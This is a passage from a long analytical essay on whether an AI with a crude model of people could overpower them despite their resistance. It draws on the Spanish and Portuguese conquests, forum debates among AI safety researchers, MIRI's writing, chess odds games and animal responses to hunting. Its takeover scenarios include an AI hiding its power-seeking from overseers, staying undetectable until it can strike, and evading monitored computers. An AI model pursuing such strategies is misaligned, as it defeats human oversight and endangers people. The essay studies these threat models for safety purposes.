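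Pizarro had to find out as he went where power lay in the Inca empire and who was quarrelling with whom. *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* describes how hard it was for the conquistadors to tell who mattered in an unfamiliar culture. Unlike the Incas, though, Pizarro had a precedent to study. He came after Cortés, and their strategies were so similar that Kokotajlo presumes he had learned from him.

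Pizarro could apparently be ignorant about most of Inca life as long as he was right that whoever held the emperor, Atahualpa, could control the empire. The eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu thought that this depended on how obedient Atahualpa's subjects were. In a passage that the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov quotes in *The Morality of Conquest*, Montesquieu says that Peru's generals would have saved the empire if they had obeyed their captive ruler less.

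Kokotajlo suggests that the Incas misjudged Pizarro twice. They did not think he had the will, or perhaps the ability, to kidnap their emperor, and after the kidnapping they thought the emperor would be safe if they cooperated. Pizarro gave orders through the emperor for months and then murdered him. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk compared this to the claim that people could not predict a superior mind, because the kidnapping was so far outside what the Incas expected. Another replied that the Incas understood deception perfectly well but lacked experience of meeting strangers from unknown cultures. Thinking of kidnapping a king does not take a superior mind, so the second explanation seems better.

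After Atahualpa's death, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco could observe the Spaniards at close range. He escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. His followers lost heart, some deserted, and he eventually retreated. The Spaniards then fought a civil war but still kept control, and by 1572 their dominance was complete.

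The passivity objection predicts the first half of this story. Manco had come to know the invaders, and four times he caught them where they were weak and destroyed them. But he still lost the war. In Kokotajlo's brief account, he failed because he could not hold his own side together, and understanding the Spaniards better would not have fixed that. He also began late, when the Spaniards already held the capital and had local allies.

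### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

In 1506, Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal draw up a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of the trade. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed it by 1513, though an assault on Aden failed that year. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. His enemies were far richer and had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. He relied on local allies, whom he won by taking sides in local conflicts. Plague and civil war played no part in his success.

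For that reason, Albuquerque is the strongest of the three cases against the view that disease explains the conquests. He is also the weakest evidence that conquerors can succeed with little local knowledge, because the Portuguese had been sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts for more than a century. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque and Pizarro knew more than Cortés at the start, although they still had to learn much about local politics on the way. Albuquerque also had more support from home than the other two, and he wanted ports rather than whole empires.

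Kokotajlo says little about what the rulers of these ports got wrong. They may have expected the Portuguese to behave like other foreign merchants, who wanted to trade in a port rather than own it, but this is only a guess.

### Did the Spanish understand their opponents better?

Kokotajlo believes strategic and diplomatic cunning must be part of the explanation, because technology alone would not have been enough. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. They would have known Mexico far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered it. He thinks the conquistadors' real advantage was practice at entering strange societies and setting their factions against each other.

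If so, general experience of conquest was worth more than detailed knowledge of Mexico. But ships from Spain would not have kept arriving to resupply the 500 local warriors in the thought experiment, so their failure would not show that inexperience was the cause.

Todorov had made a bolder claim of this sort in *The Conquest of America* (1982). As Kirkus Reviews summarises it, Europeans were better at taking in the existence of people utterly unlike themselves, and they used what they learned to dominate them. Todorov argued that the Spaniards communicated with other people and asked what to do, while the Aztecs looked for messages from the world and asked how to know. He thought this left the Aztecs unable to improvise. In his later essay, Todorov calls it incontestable that the Spaniards adapted psychologically faster. He asks why strange bearded men should have paralysed the Aztecs when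 strange beardless men did not paralyse the Spaniards.

If Todorov is right, Kokotajlo's reply is much weaker than it looks. On his account, the Aztecs could have acted as strategic rivals but failed to, so their defeat would show little about opponents who do model their attackers.

The historian Inga Clendinnen, who examined Todorov's book in an essay, read the accounts of the fighting quite differently. Townsend reports that Clendinnen saw no sign that omens or astrology guided the warriors defending Tenochtitlan. They put immediate practical concerns first. They respected the horses but despised the Spaniards, and when they could, they killed Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, the way they killed criminals. They sacrificed captives within sight of the Spanish lines to frighten the enemy.

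Townsend gives many more examples of quick learning. The Aztecs made extra-long spears to bring down horsemen. Their canoeists learned to zigzag so fast that gunners could not aim at them, and once lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them. The Aztecs made captured crossbowmen either shoot at their own side or teach Aztec soldiers to shoot, but the bolts went astray. After capturing a cannon, they realized they had neither the skill nor the ammunition to use it, so they sank it in the lake to keep it from the Spaniards.

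Most of this happened late in the war, and the Aztecs often lacked the materials to act on what they had learned, but they could clearly improvise. Susan Kellogg (2003), in *Encountering People, Creating Texts*, writes that Todorov's portrait of the Aztecs had come to look more ethnocentric since his book appeared, although she still admires his account of how Spanish knowledge grew in stages. Both judgments seem fair, because his evidence that the Spaniards learned is good, but he was wrong to think that the Aztecs could not.

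### Steel, ships and smallpox

A different objection to Kokotajlo is that the winners' advantages were large, not modest. Townsend thinks the Spaniards came close to disaster more than once, but that they or another expedition soon after them were bound to win. On open ground they were nearly invincible. In the final campaign, Cortés did not report a death among his men until after several weeks and many battles. Arrows seldom pierced metal armour, and three horsemen could turn a desperate fight into a rout. She also counts ships, navigation and printing among the Spaniards' advantages, because they brought reinforcements and spread information.

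Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Historians also disagree about which weapons mattered. According to Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, Restall credits the long steel sword rather than guns or horses, but the reviewer thinks he badly underrates the mounted lancer.

Technology probably also explains some of what looks like diplomacy. After a serious Spanish defeat, in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty men, many of Cortés's allies left him. Historians usually say that they came back when the Aztec priests' prophecy of victory within eight days failed. Townsend points out that in Cortés's own account they came back just after a new ship had brought powder and crossbows. The allies were judging who would win, and ships were good evidence that the Spanish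 would. The more we attribute these conquests to steel and ships, the more they support the other reply to the passivity objection, that a large enough advantage makes resistance ineffective.

Disease raises a similar problem. Two readers of Kokotajlo's post, including Matthew Barnett, objected that he had understated its role. Kokotajlo at first agreed and added a caveat to his conclusion, saying that small forces could win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later read three long history books on the subject, withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct.

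A simple calculation shows why he might think so. If the Aztec empire had five million people and disease killed nine-tenths of them, the 500,000 survivors would still have outnumbered Cortés's first force by a thousand to one. Something other than disease would then have to explain most of his success. But an epidemic can destroy a much larger share of a society's strength than of its population, because it kills commanders and officials and leaves people fighting over who replaces them.

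Townsend doubts that smallpox decided the war in Mexico, since it weakened Cortés's indigenous allies as well as the Aztecs. It may have arrived with the expedition that came to arrest Cortés. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* reports the historian William Prescott's suggestion that a slave of the governor who sent the expedition carried the virus. On Townsend's dating, Cortés was only a guest in Tenochtitlan before the expedition arrived. If he had already been ruling the city for months, his success up to then would owe nothing to the epidemic.

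Disease is harder to discount in Peru, because the plague and the civil war were both under way when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo can reasonably answer that civil wars are common and that an AI might also find a society in turmoil, but this makes his claim narrower than the one he returned to.

The Spaniards did not understand smallpox or aim it at anyone, so their opponents could not have foreseen it by studying Spanish plans. To whatever extent smallpox decided these wars, the Aztecs and Incas lost much as a population that could not plan at all would have lost. To that extent, the conquests are closer to humanity's success against other species than to a victory over strategic rivals.

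None of the three cases combines a tiny force, a crude world model and a healthy, united opponent. Cortés comes closest, but he had tens of thousands of allies by the end. Pizarro was helped by a plague and a civil war, and Albuquerque had a century of Portuguese experience.

### The expeditions that failed

Three successes do not show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo anticipates the complaint that he picked convenient cases. He had not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began writing. He predicted from the other two conquests that there would be a third of the same kind around that time, looked for one and found it. He also argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, so there can't be a long list of forgotten failures against similar empires.

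The successful prediction is some evidence that Cortés and Pizarro were not just lucky. But searching for a third success and finding it does not reveal how many attempts failed. When an audience member asked about the failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that the same thing very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

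Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led one of the failures. He landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived to reach Mexico. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's groom and seen how Spanish cavalry fought. The Mapuche later drove the Spaniards out of most of the south and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. They are a much better example for the passivity objection than Manco Inca, because they learned from the invaders and kept the territory they regained.

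The Mapuche also had no emperor to kidnap. Todorov reports Montesquieu's observation that American peoples without despotic rulers resisted the Spanish for much longer. Kidnapping the ruler worked in Peru because of how Peru was governed, and a conquistador who relied on it elsewhere would have been working from an incomplete model of his opponents.

Townsend sees a more uniform pattern, in which Europeans kept beating larger numbers all over the Americas and later in Africa. The historian John Elliott, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, is more cautious, saying that by 1540 Spanish sovereignty was more effective in some regions than in others. Statistics on wars between unequal sides are a better guide to the odds than any list of famous conquests. But they would not capture the advantage Spain had in being able to send another expedition after a failure, when an empire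 that lost once might not get a second chance.

### Crude models or fast learning

These conquests might show that crude models are enough to beat strategic opponents, or that the side that improves its model faster wins. Only the first conclusion would help an AI that kept making the same strange mistakes while people learned to exploit them.

The Spanish conquests are some evidence that attackers without an accurate picture of a society can still defeat it, even when its people are intelligent and trying to stop them. Cortés took Tenochtitlan even though he did not know why Moctezuma had let him in, his men provoked an uprising that nearly destroyed them, and the catapult they built during the siege did not work. Pizarro captured the Inca Empire with one good idea about how it was run.

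But Cortés had two years after landing to improve his model of the Aztecs before he took Tenochtitlan, and most of the people fighting beside him had known the Aztecs all their lives. He needed to find those people and judge when they were telling the truth. A rival general could pay the villagers at the mountain pass to lie, but Cortés's informants had a strong reason to be honest, because they also wanted the Aztecs beaten. The Tlaxcalans, however, understood the Aztecs far better than they understood the Spaniards, who broke the treaties with their allies after the war.

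Overall, the evidence favours the second conclusion. Cortés and Pizarro both started ignorant but learned what they most needed to know before their opponents did. Moctezuma watched the Spaniards carefully from the beginning but could not discover how much support they had overseas. Atahualpa was already a prisoner when he learned what Pizarro was capable of.

The second conclusion needs a qualification. The defenders of Tenochtitlan learned quickly and lost, and so did Manco Inca. Learning helped only when it came early enough and people had the means to act on it. The Aztecs knew what a cannon could do, but they had no means of using theirs and had to sink it. Because the side that learned sooner also had the steel and the ships, we can't tell from these cases how much learning contributed by itself.

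So Kokotajlo's examples refute the strongest version of the passivity objection, which says that an agent that starts with a crude model of its opponents will always lose if they model it in return. They give much less support to the idea that an agent can win without improving its model. An AI in Cortés's position would have to learn about people faster than they learned about it, and would probably need help from some of them.

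An AI would also differ from Cortés in not being human. Because the conquistadors were human, they knew a good deal about the people in a society even when they knew nothing about the society itself. Cortés could guess that cities forced to pay tribute would resent it, and that people would rather submit than watch their houses burn. Pizarro could guess that soldiers would hesitate if an attack might kill their ruler. The conquistadors were ignorant of languages, distances and alliances, but an interpreter could correct much of that in a few conversations.

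An AI might lack some understanding of people that the conquistadors had. It could know every alliance in detail and still misjudge what would frighten or anger people, although an AI trained on human writing would have read a great deal about fear and anger. Any such mistakes would probably be stranger than Cortés's, and an interpreter might not think to correct them.

But being human had helped the defenders too. Moctezuma and Atahualpa could draw on what they knew about ambition and greed, and they still failed to predict what the Spaniards would do. People trying to predict an AI would start with less of this kind of knowledge. They might have better ways of studying it than the defenders had of studying the Spaniards, such as running a copy of it to see what it would do.

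## The reply that a strong enough AI could ignore resistance

The other main reply to the passivity objection is that people's ability to model an AI matters only while they are close enough to it in power to use what they learn. The Aztecs, for example, learned a good deal about how the Spaniards fought and still lost. With a large enough advantage, an AI could ignore people, however carefully they studied it.

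### Building over a flower

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues for something like this in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022). He starts with the Hawaii chaff flower, which is extinct although nobody set out to kill it. People were building things nearby and probably weren't thinking much about the flower. Wentworth guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions humans cause happen in roughly this way, through deforestation, pesticides, construction or the arrival of new predators and parasites. He expects that an AI would also kill people as a side effect, perhaps by dumping waste heat from its computers or removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting.

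The 99% may be too high, since hunting drove the great auk, Steller's sea cow and other species extinct. But the example illustrates a point that the passivity objection tends to overlook, which is that a gap in one side's world model endangers that side only if something can exploit it. The builders had a large gap where the flower should have been, and it did them no harm because the flower could not take advantage of it.

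However, a flower is about as passive as an opponent can be, and anyone who accepts the passivity objection will say that people are different. A defender of the reply therefore needs an example in which the losing side can plan.

### Protesters nobody needs to notice

Wentworth imagines himself in a dispute over some policy with a few dozen people whose IQs are around 85. At best, he thinks, they organise a small protest, but more often they hold a meeting or two and then do nothing. Meanwhile he finds out how the relevant office works, reads the laws, identifies the one or two officials he needs to convince, and goes to see them. He can leave the protesters out of his plans because they don't know who those officials are and will probably protest somewhere the officials will never see.

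He thinks this is a good analogy for humanity facing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a human can. He doesn't think the AI would need to be vastly superhuman. He also doubts people would resist much. They would object if an AI tried to replace a president, but he expects it to seek practical control over things most people don't keep track of.

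The protesters are a better example than the flower, because they know they have an opponent and are trying to stop him. But he doesn't beat them with a crude world model. He may know little about them, but unlike them, he knows exactly how the decision gets made.

The dispute also takes place inside a system that protects him, so the protesters can't lock him in a room or cut off his telephone. People could do the equivalent to an AI as long as it ran on computers they controlled.

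### Getting caught early

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, made much the same point in a comment under Wentworth's post. He conceded that a powerful enough AI could probably take over without explicitly thinking about human resistance. For example, people who build a house where a colony of ants lives may manage to live there even if all the ants cooperate against them and they never try to stop the ants.

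But he thought this a much less likely route to disaster than deliberate deception. People don't want an AI to seize power, so they will look for signs that it is trying to. The most obvious reason for them to miss the signs is that the AI is hiding them, which requires it to think about what people will notice. Wentworth agreed that they differed here, and said he expected AGI to be so much more powerful than people that the ants were the right comparison.

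Rohin Shah, a third researcher in the exchange, argued that more intelligence might not remove the problem. While an AI runs on computers that people oversee and can turn off, many of its easiest plans, perhaps including asking people for more resources, would give it away. It has to choose more laborious plans instead, and Shah could not see why it would do so unless it was taking people's reactions into account. He thought this held even for a much more intelligent AI, because the argument depends on which plans would get the AI caught, not on how clever it is. He had more sympathy for Wentworth's view if the AI was loose on the internet, using computers that nobody was watching.

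Shah's argument seems right to me as far as it goes, and it changes what the reply has to show.

Whether an AI can ignore resistance depends less on how intelligent it is than on what people can still do to it. A highly intelligent system on a closely watched computer has to account for what its watchers expect, while a less intelligent one running on thousands of machines that nobody controls may not have to.

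An AI that has to hide relies on its predictions about people, so gaps in those predictions become dangerous to it again. It might know that its developers read its messages but not that the electricity company queries unusual bills. If people discovered that the AI never took bills into account, they would know to check bills for signs of it.

### How large an advantage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares people facing a superintelligence to crabgrass at a construction site. As a minimum estimate of the AI's advantage, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 200 years of thinking a week. If a government took one day to agree on a response, the scientists would have had the equivalent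 of 27 years to prepare for it.

MIRI admits that experiments would slow this down, and the delay could be large. Suppose that 1% of the time needed to develop a weapon goes to physical tests that nobody can speed up. Thinking 10,000 times faster would then make the whole job only about 99 times faster, so a week of work would achieve what otherwise takes about two years, not 200. That would still be an enormous advantage. MIRI also expects fast thinkers to reduce the need for slow tests by planning as carefully as space probe designers do and by using tiny machines to run experiments quickly.

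But the AI that MIRI describes could ignore people only after it had won. MIRI says that an AI too powerful to see humans as threats would still wipe them out as a side effect of its building work. But it also says that humans are a potential threat to any superintelligence, because they could build a second one with different goals, and that the first would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. To do that, it would have to model people well enough to fool them.

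### Strategies that nobody could foresee

Some people reach the same pessimistic conclusion without assuming that the AI has an overwhelming advantage in force. They argue that humans could not foresee a superior mind's plans and so could not defend against them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possibilities in their own minds (*Cognitive uncontainability*, 2015). A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure it won't knock the board over. The problem disappears in a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw with someone who knows the basic strategy.

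In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the AI's winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century would understand cooling a house by running river water through it, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. An AI that knew things humans don't might have many strategies that people wouldn't recognise.

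The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as one of several impossibility results about AI. He compares it to Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will produce a particular output. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's principle that the only way to predict some complex programs is to run them. But Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from correctly predicting what one program will do in one situation. And if people must run a program to predict it, defenders who have a copy can do so.

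### Predicting a mistake

The usual argument for unpredictability uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well by making that move, so a player weaker than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

A weaker chess player who can't predict Deep Blue's exact moves can still predict that he will lose. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the player assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. His predictions for any single turn are the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason he missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

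The argument about Deep Blue doesn't rule out finding a weakness, which is different from predicting either the moves or the result. Predicting all of Deep Blue's good moves would take a player as strong as Deep Blue, but predicting one of its mistakes would not. A lorry driver may know that her satnav always sends her under a bridge that is too low for her lorry, even though she couldn't plan routes across the whole country as well as it does.

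Yudkowsky himself notes that a system less competent than people can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about. An AI with a crude world model might be somewhere between Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Some of its strange moves would be brilliant and others would be errors, and people might not be able to tell which were which until too late. The difficulty this creates for defenders is a reason to test the AI beforehand, and it doesn't prove that testing would find nothing.

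Defenders who start far enough ahead may not need to find a mistake. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing ten games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which began each game without its queen. titotal won nine of them by protecting every piece, avoiding complications and trading pieces whenever possible, none of which requires foreseeing Stockfish's plans. Even trades increase the human's relative lead. On the usual scale of piece values, the human starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, it is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%.

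With a smaller lead, only a very good player can hold their own against such a program. According to the report *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela Chess Zero, another very strong program, breaks even in slow games when it starts without one of its knights against opponents rated about 2,600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

In a contest with an AI, people would start with control of most resources, including the power stations, computers and armies. But they might not know when the contest had begun or be able to see everything the AI was doing. The AI might be able to recruit people or take over their machines before they realised they needed to be cautious.

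### What people can understand

Vinding thinks that chimpanzees' ignorance of humans is a poor guide to what humans could know about an AI, and also quotes the writer Ramez Naam. Naam imagines a computer large enough to surround a star, and says he can still describe mathematically the limits on how much computing it could do. He can also say that signals between several such computers would take time to travel and that different patterns of information inside them would probably compete for finite resources, whereas chimpanzees know nothing comparable about people.

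The air conditioner example poses a difficulty for this argument, because people in the Middle Ages had language and abstract thought but still could not have recognised an air conditioner. Vinding would presumably answer that they lacked modern science, which people can acquire only once. But the article *strong uncontainability* asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

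Both may be right about different subjects. According to the same article, people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily clever agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, but human psychology is complicated, poorly understood and full of surprising tricks. An AI trying to take control might well have to do it by influencing people, so their knowledge of physics would protect them less than Vinding's examples suggest.

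The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Vinding. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he answers the worry that AGIs might be to humans as humans are to insects. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, except where they lack speed or memory, and that technology can make up for both. In an earlier book, he called the idea that superhumans might understand things people never could "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

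Critics doubt that understanding is so easy to extend. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* replies that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. A reader in the forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but without any idea why he was doing it. Patel, interviewing Deutsch in *David Deutsch*, questions whether anyone can expand the brain's speed and memory so easily.

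In a contest, the exception Deutsch makes for speed matters more than his rule. Suppose an AI performs a trillion calculations to choose a single word. A person working with pencil and paper at one calculation a second could reproduce them, but it would take more than 30,000 years. People would need computers to keep up, and their success would depend on who had the better computers and whether people could trust the programs running on theirs.

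But defenders may only need to understand one of the AI's weaknesses in time to use it. They could do that even if Deutsch is wrong and there are ideas people can never grasp, because the AI's mistakes need not be among them. And if people can understand anything, as Deutsch claims, they could still understand the weakness too late to use it.

### Where the advantage would come from

If an AI could ignore resistance, people would be a passive environment to it. In the earlier calculation, defenders who looked for gaps cut the AI's chance of success from 82% to 56%. If the AI were so powerful that their steering worked only 1% of the time, instead of half the time, its chance of success would be about 81%. A large advantage can therefore almost cancel the defenders' effect, but the AI can still fail through its own mistakes.

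The AI's strength also has to come from somewhere. Wentworth beats the protesters because he knows how the office works. MIRI expects a superintelligence to defeat people through better technology, as a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. In both cases, the stronger side wins because it better understands what decides the contest. The more such knowledge the AI is assumed to have, the less the reply supports the original claim that a crude world model is enough.

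The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI wouldn't need an overwhelming advantage if its decisions were slightly but consistently better than those of any group of people opposing it. Its example is a game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, so a lead of 12,000 points gives odds of 6,561 to 1. But the essay also says that experts get so far ahead by eliminating mistakes that opponents can exploit. An AI with a crude model of people would still make many such mistakes.

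Deutsch writes that early people's cultural knowledge was "extremely crude and full of dangerous errors" but good enough to outclass all other large organisms. Crude knowledge was enough because other animals had nothing like it. An AI facing people would have to outclass human physics, engineering, intelligence services and a long written record of how people deceive one another. A world model that managed this would not be crude compared with what people know, though it might still be crude compared with the world itself.

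The best defense of the original claim is that the AI's knowledge might be uneven. Like the builders who knew about concrete and not about flowers, it might be excellent at engineering and poor at understanding people. Once it had its own factories, power supply and weapons, its mistakes about people might hardly matter. But it would have to get those things while people still owned them and could switch it off, and until then its mistakes about people could make it fail.

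## How passive the biosphere was

The passivity objection's premise that the biosphere never fought back is doubtful as stated, though both replies grant it. Whales, insects and elephants have all changed in response to human attacks, some of them quickly.

### Real time and evolutionary time

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the theory of the cognitive niche to explain why other species lost. The psychologist Steven Pinker sets it out in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Almost every food except fruit is part of another organism's body, which that organism would do better to keep. Animals therefore evolve speed, armour and stealth, and plants, which can't run away, evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve better weapons or livers in turn, and the contest continues over many generations.

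Humans get past these defences by reasoning about cause and effect and by working together. They think up a trap or a way of soaking the poison out of a root, see whether it works, improve it and teach it to others, all within a lifetime. On this theory, their prey can respond only as fast as the survivors breed. Pinker says this gives humans "a tremendous advantage in evolutionary arms races".

He quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on how the Yanomamö people of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live several feet underground in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters look for a cloud of insects that gathers only at occupied burrows. They fill the burrow with smoke from burning termite nests, block the other entrances where smoke comes out, and listen for movement underground. On one occasion they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed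 it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where it stopped. He laid the vine along the ground to mark the place, and they dug up the armadillo on the first try.

A crude model of armadillos was enough for the hunters because a burrow is a fixed defence. Pinker says that reasoning like theirs relies on intuitive ideas, such as the idea that each species has a hidden essence, which is wrong as biology but useful for predicting what an animal will do. Armadillos might eventually evolve to dig deeper burrows, but the hunters would find a longer vine sooner.

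The theory therefore describes a biosphere that is slow rather than passive, more like the rats in the grain stores than the loose rock above the road. A defence that takes a thousand years to evolve may be good enough against a predator whose teeth evolve just as slowly. But it may be useless against a technique that someone invented last week, and to the inventor an opponent that slow looks passive.

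This matters for the objection because humans may have won by adapting faster than other species, rather than because nothing opposed them. But the theory may exaggerate the difference in speed, since animals can learn as well as evolve, and some species evolve very fast.

### Animals that did not run

Prey that does not recognise people as dangerous comes closest to real passivity. In 1835, Charles Darwin found the birds of the Galápagos Islands so tame that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. He concluded that birds do not quickly learn to fear people, even when people persecute them, but that the fear becomes hereditary over many generations.

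Something similar may have happened on a much larger scale over the last 50,000 years or so, when most of the world's largest land animals died out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. Very few small mammals disappeared. Our World in Data puts the losses of large mammals at 21% in Africa, 35% in Eurasia, 72% in North America, 83% in South America and 88% in Australia. Near the end of this period, the world had only about five million people.

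In 1967 the American scientist Paul Martin suggested that Africa lost so few large animal species because its animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt, while animals elsewhere met skilled hunters unprepared. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014) describes the sequence of human arrivals on which such an argument depends. *Homo erectus* and similar species spread into southern Asia and parts of Europe very early, and Neanderthals and Denisovans later occupied most of the rest of Eurasia. Animals in Australia and the Americas met no humans of any kind until modern humans arrived. Losses were smallest in the regions where animals had lived with humans the longest.

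If Martin was right, the African record is evidence that the biosphere was not passive, because prey given enough time could adapt to human hunters well enough for most species to survive.

However, each part of this account is disputed, starting with whether humans caused the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), which reviews 360 papers, finds scientific opinion still deeply divided. It cites a 2018 survey in which ecologists mostly blamed humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists mostly thought the question was open and often suspected a mix of humans and climate. Svenning and colleagues, who are ecologists, argue that climate had little to do with the extinctions because they happened at very different times in different places, affected every climate from the Arctic to the tropics, and hit large animals hardest.

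No one knows how a giant ground sloth behaved when it first saw a hunter. *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research* (2018) calls the naivety of prey an assumption, and notes that some ecologists cite Martin to support it for Africa. Large animals breed so slowly that hunters could have exterminated even wary ones. If a population of 10,000 can grow by at most 2% a year and hunters kill 3% a year, it shrinks by about 1% a year, and only about 100 animals are left after 460 years. The hunters would hardly notice the decline in one lifetime.

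There is another possible explanation for Africa. A World Economic Forum article (2019) reports a study that found Africa's largest plant-eaters had been declining for more than two million years before *Homo erectus* appeared. Species that depended on woodland struggled as their surroundings changed. The article argues that *Homo erectus* may still have finished some of them off, and that the archaeological record is too poor to show the effects of early tools and fire. Either way, Africa may have lost its most vulnerable species long before the period that the percentages cover. The surviving animals would then look well adapted to humans even if none had changed.

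Naive prey is well documented on remote islands and plausible but unproven on the continents. The best evidence about how animals respond to people comes from more recent hunting, which left written records.

### Whales that learned from other whales

Darwin's view that animals are slow to learn about people seems to be wrong for sperm whales. Nineteenth-century whalers searched for them in sailing ships, then rowed out in small boats to harpoon them by hand. Some historians suspected that the whales in newly exploited waters soon became harder to catch. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell tested this in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers* (2021), using digitised logbooks from American ships in the North Pacific.

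The logbooks cover 77,749 days of searching, and crews saw sperm whales on 2,405 of them. For each sighting, Whitehead and colleagues calculated how long it had been since the first recorded sighting within 1,000 kilometres. They compared the number of whales harpooned per sighting day at different stages. This strike rate fell by about 58% over the first few years, mostly in about the first 2.4 years, and then levelled off.

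The first whalers to arrive were no more skilled than those who came later, which rules out one way this could have happened without the whales learning anything. Outside the North Pacific, in waters where whaling was older, ships that had entered a North Pacific region early killed and processed 0.80 whales per sighting day, compared with 0.77 for ships that came five to nine years after the first sighting.

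Or the whalers might have killed the easiest whales first, leaving the harder ones. Whitehead and colleagues modeled this mathematically, but the strike rate in their model fell too gradually. Even the best fit required an unlikely population, in which whalers harpooned 2.2% of the whales at every sighting and the rest at only 1.6% of sightings.

A harder question is how the whales could have learned so fast. Female sperm whales live in family units of about ten, and two units often travel together for a week or two. Whitehead and colleagues estimate that on any given day the chance of whalers sighting a particular group was about 0.0003, or roughly 11% over a year. If units learned only from their own encounters, the share with any experience after T years would be:

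1 − e^(−0.114 × T)

After 2.4 years this is only about 24%. But suppose that an inexperienced unit copies an experienced one when whalers attack them together. With about two units in a group, the share of groups containing at least one experienced unit is roughly:

1 − e^(−2.07 × 0.114 × T)

After 2.4 years this is about 43%. The model with copying accounts for 40% of the variation in the strike rate, while the model in which units learn alone and the one in which the easiest whales die first each account for 28%.

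This is indirect evidence, because the logbooks record how many whales the crews harpooned and not what the whales did. Whitehead and colleagues accept that several of the other explanations might together produce a steep fall. But whalers did write that the whales warned one another, fled upwind and sometimes attacked the boats. The whales may also have stopped gathering at the surface to fight with their jaws and tails, as they do against killer whales. This often works against killer whales, but it would have made them easy targets for men with harpoons.

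Copying can also preserve a bad habit. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* accepts that social learning probably explains the fall in strikes, but contrasts this with a population of killer whales that still prefers Chinook salmon, even though the salmon have become scarce and there is other prey it could eat. That population has declined.

The sperm whales' response took less than a fifth of a generation, which is much too fast for evolution. It cut the whalers' success by more than half, so the whales were not passive. But they began to respond only after the attacks had started, and the strike rate stopped falling after a few years. Whalers later acquired explosive harpoons, and engines that made swimming upwind useless as a defense. In the twentieth century they killed far more sperm whales than whalers in open boats ever had.

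### Voices at the waterhole

Many land animals now fear people more than any other predator. In *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023) put cameras and loudspeakers at waterholes in and around Kruger National Park, which has one of the world's largest remaining lion populations. When an animal came within about ten metres, the speakers played people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling, dogs barking, gunshots or, for comparison, birds, all at the same volume.

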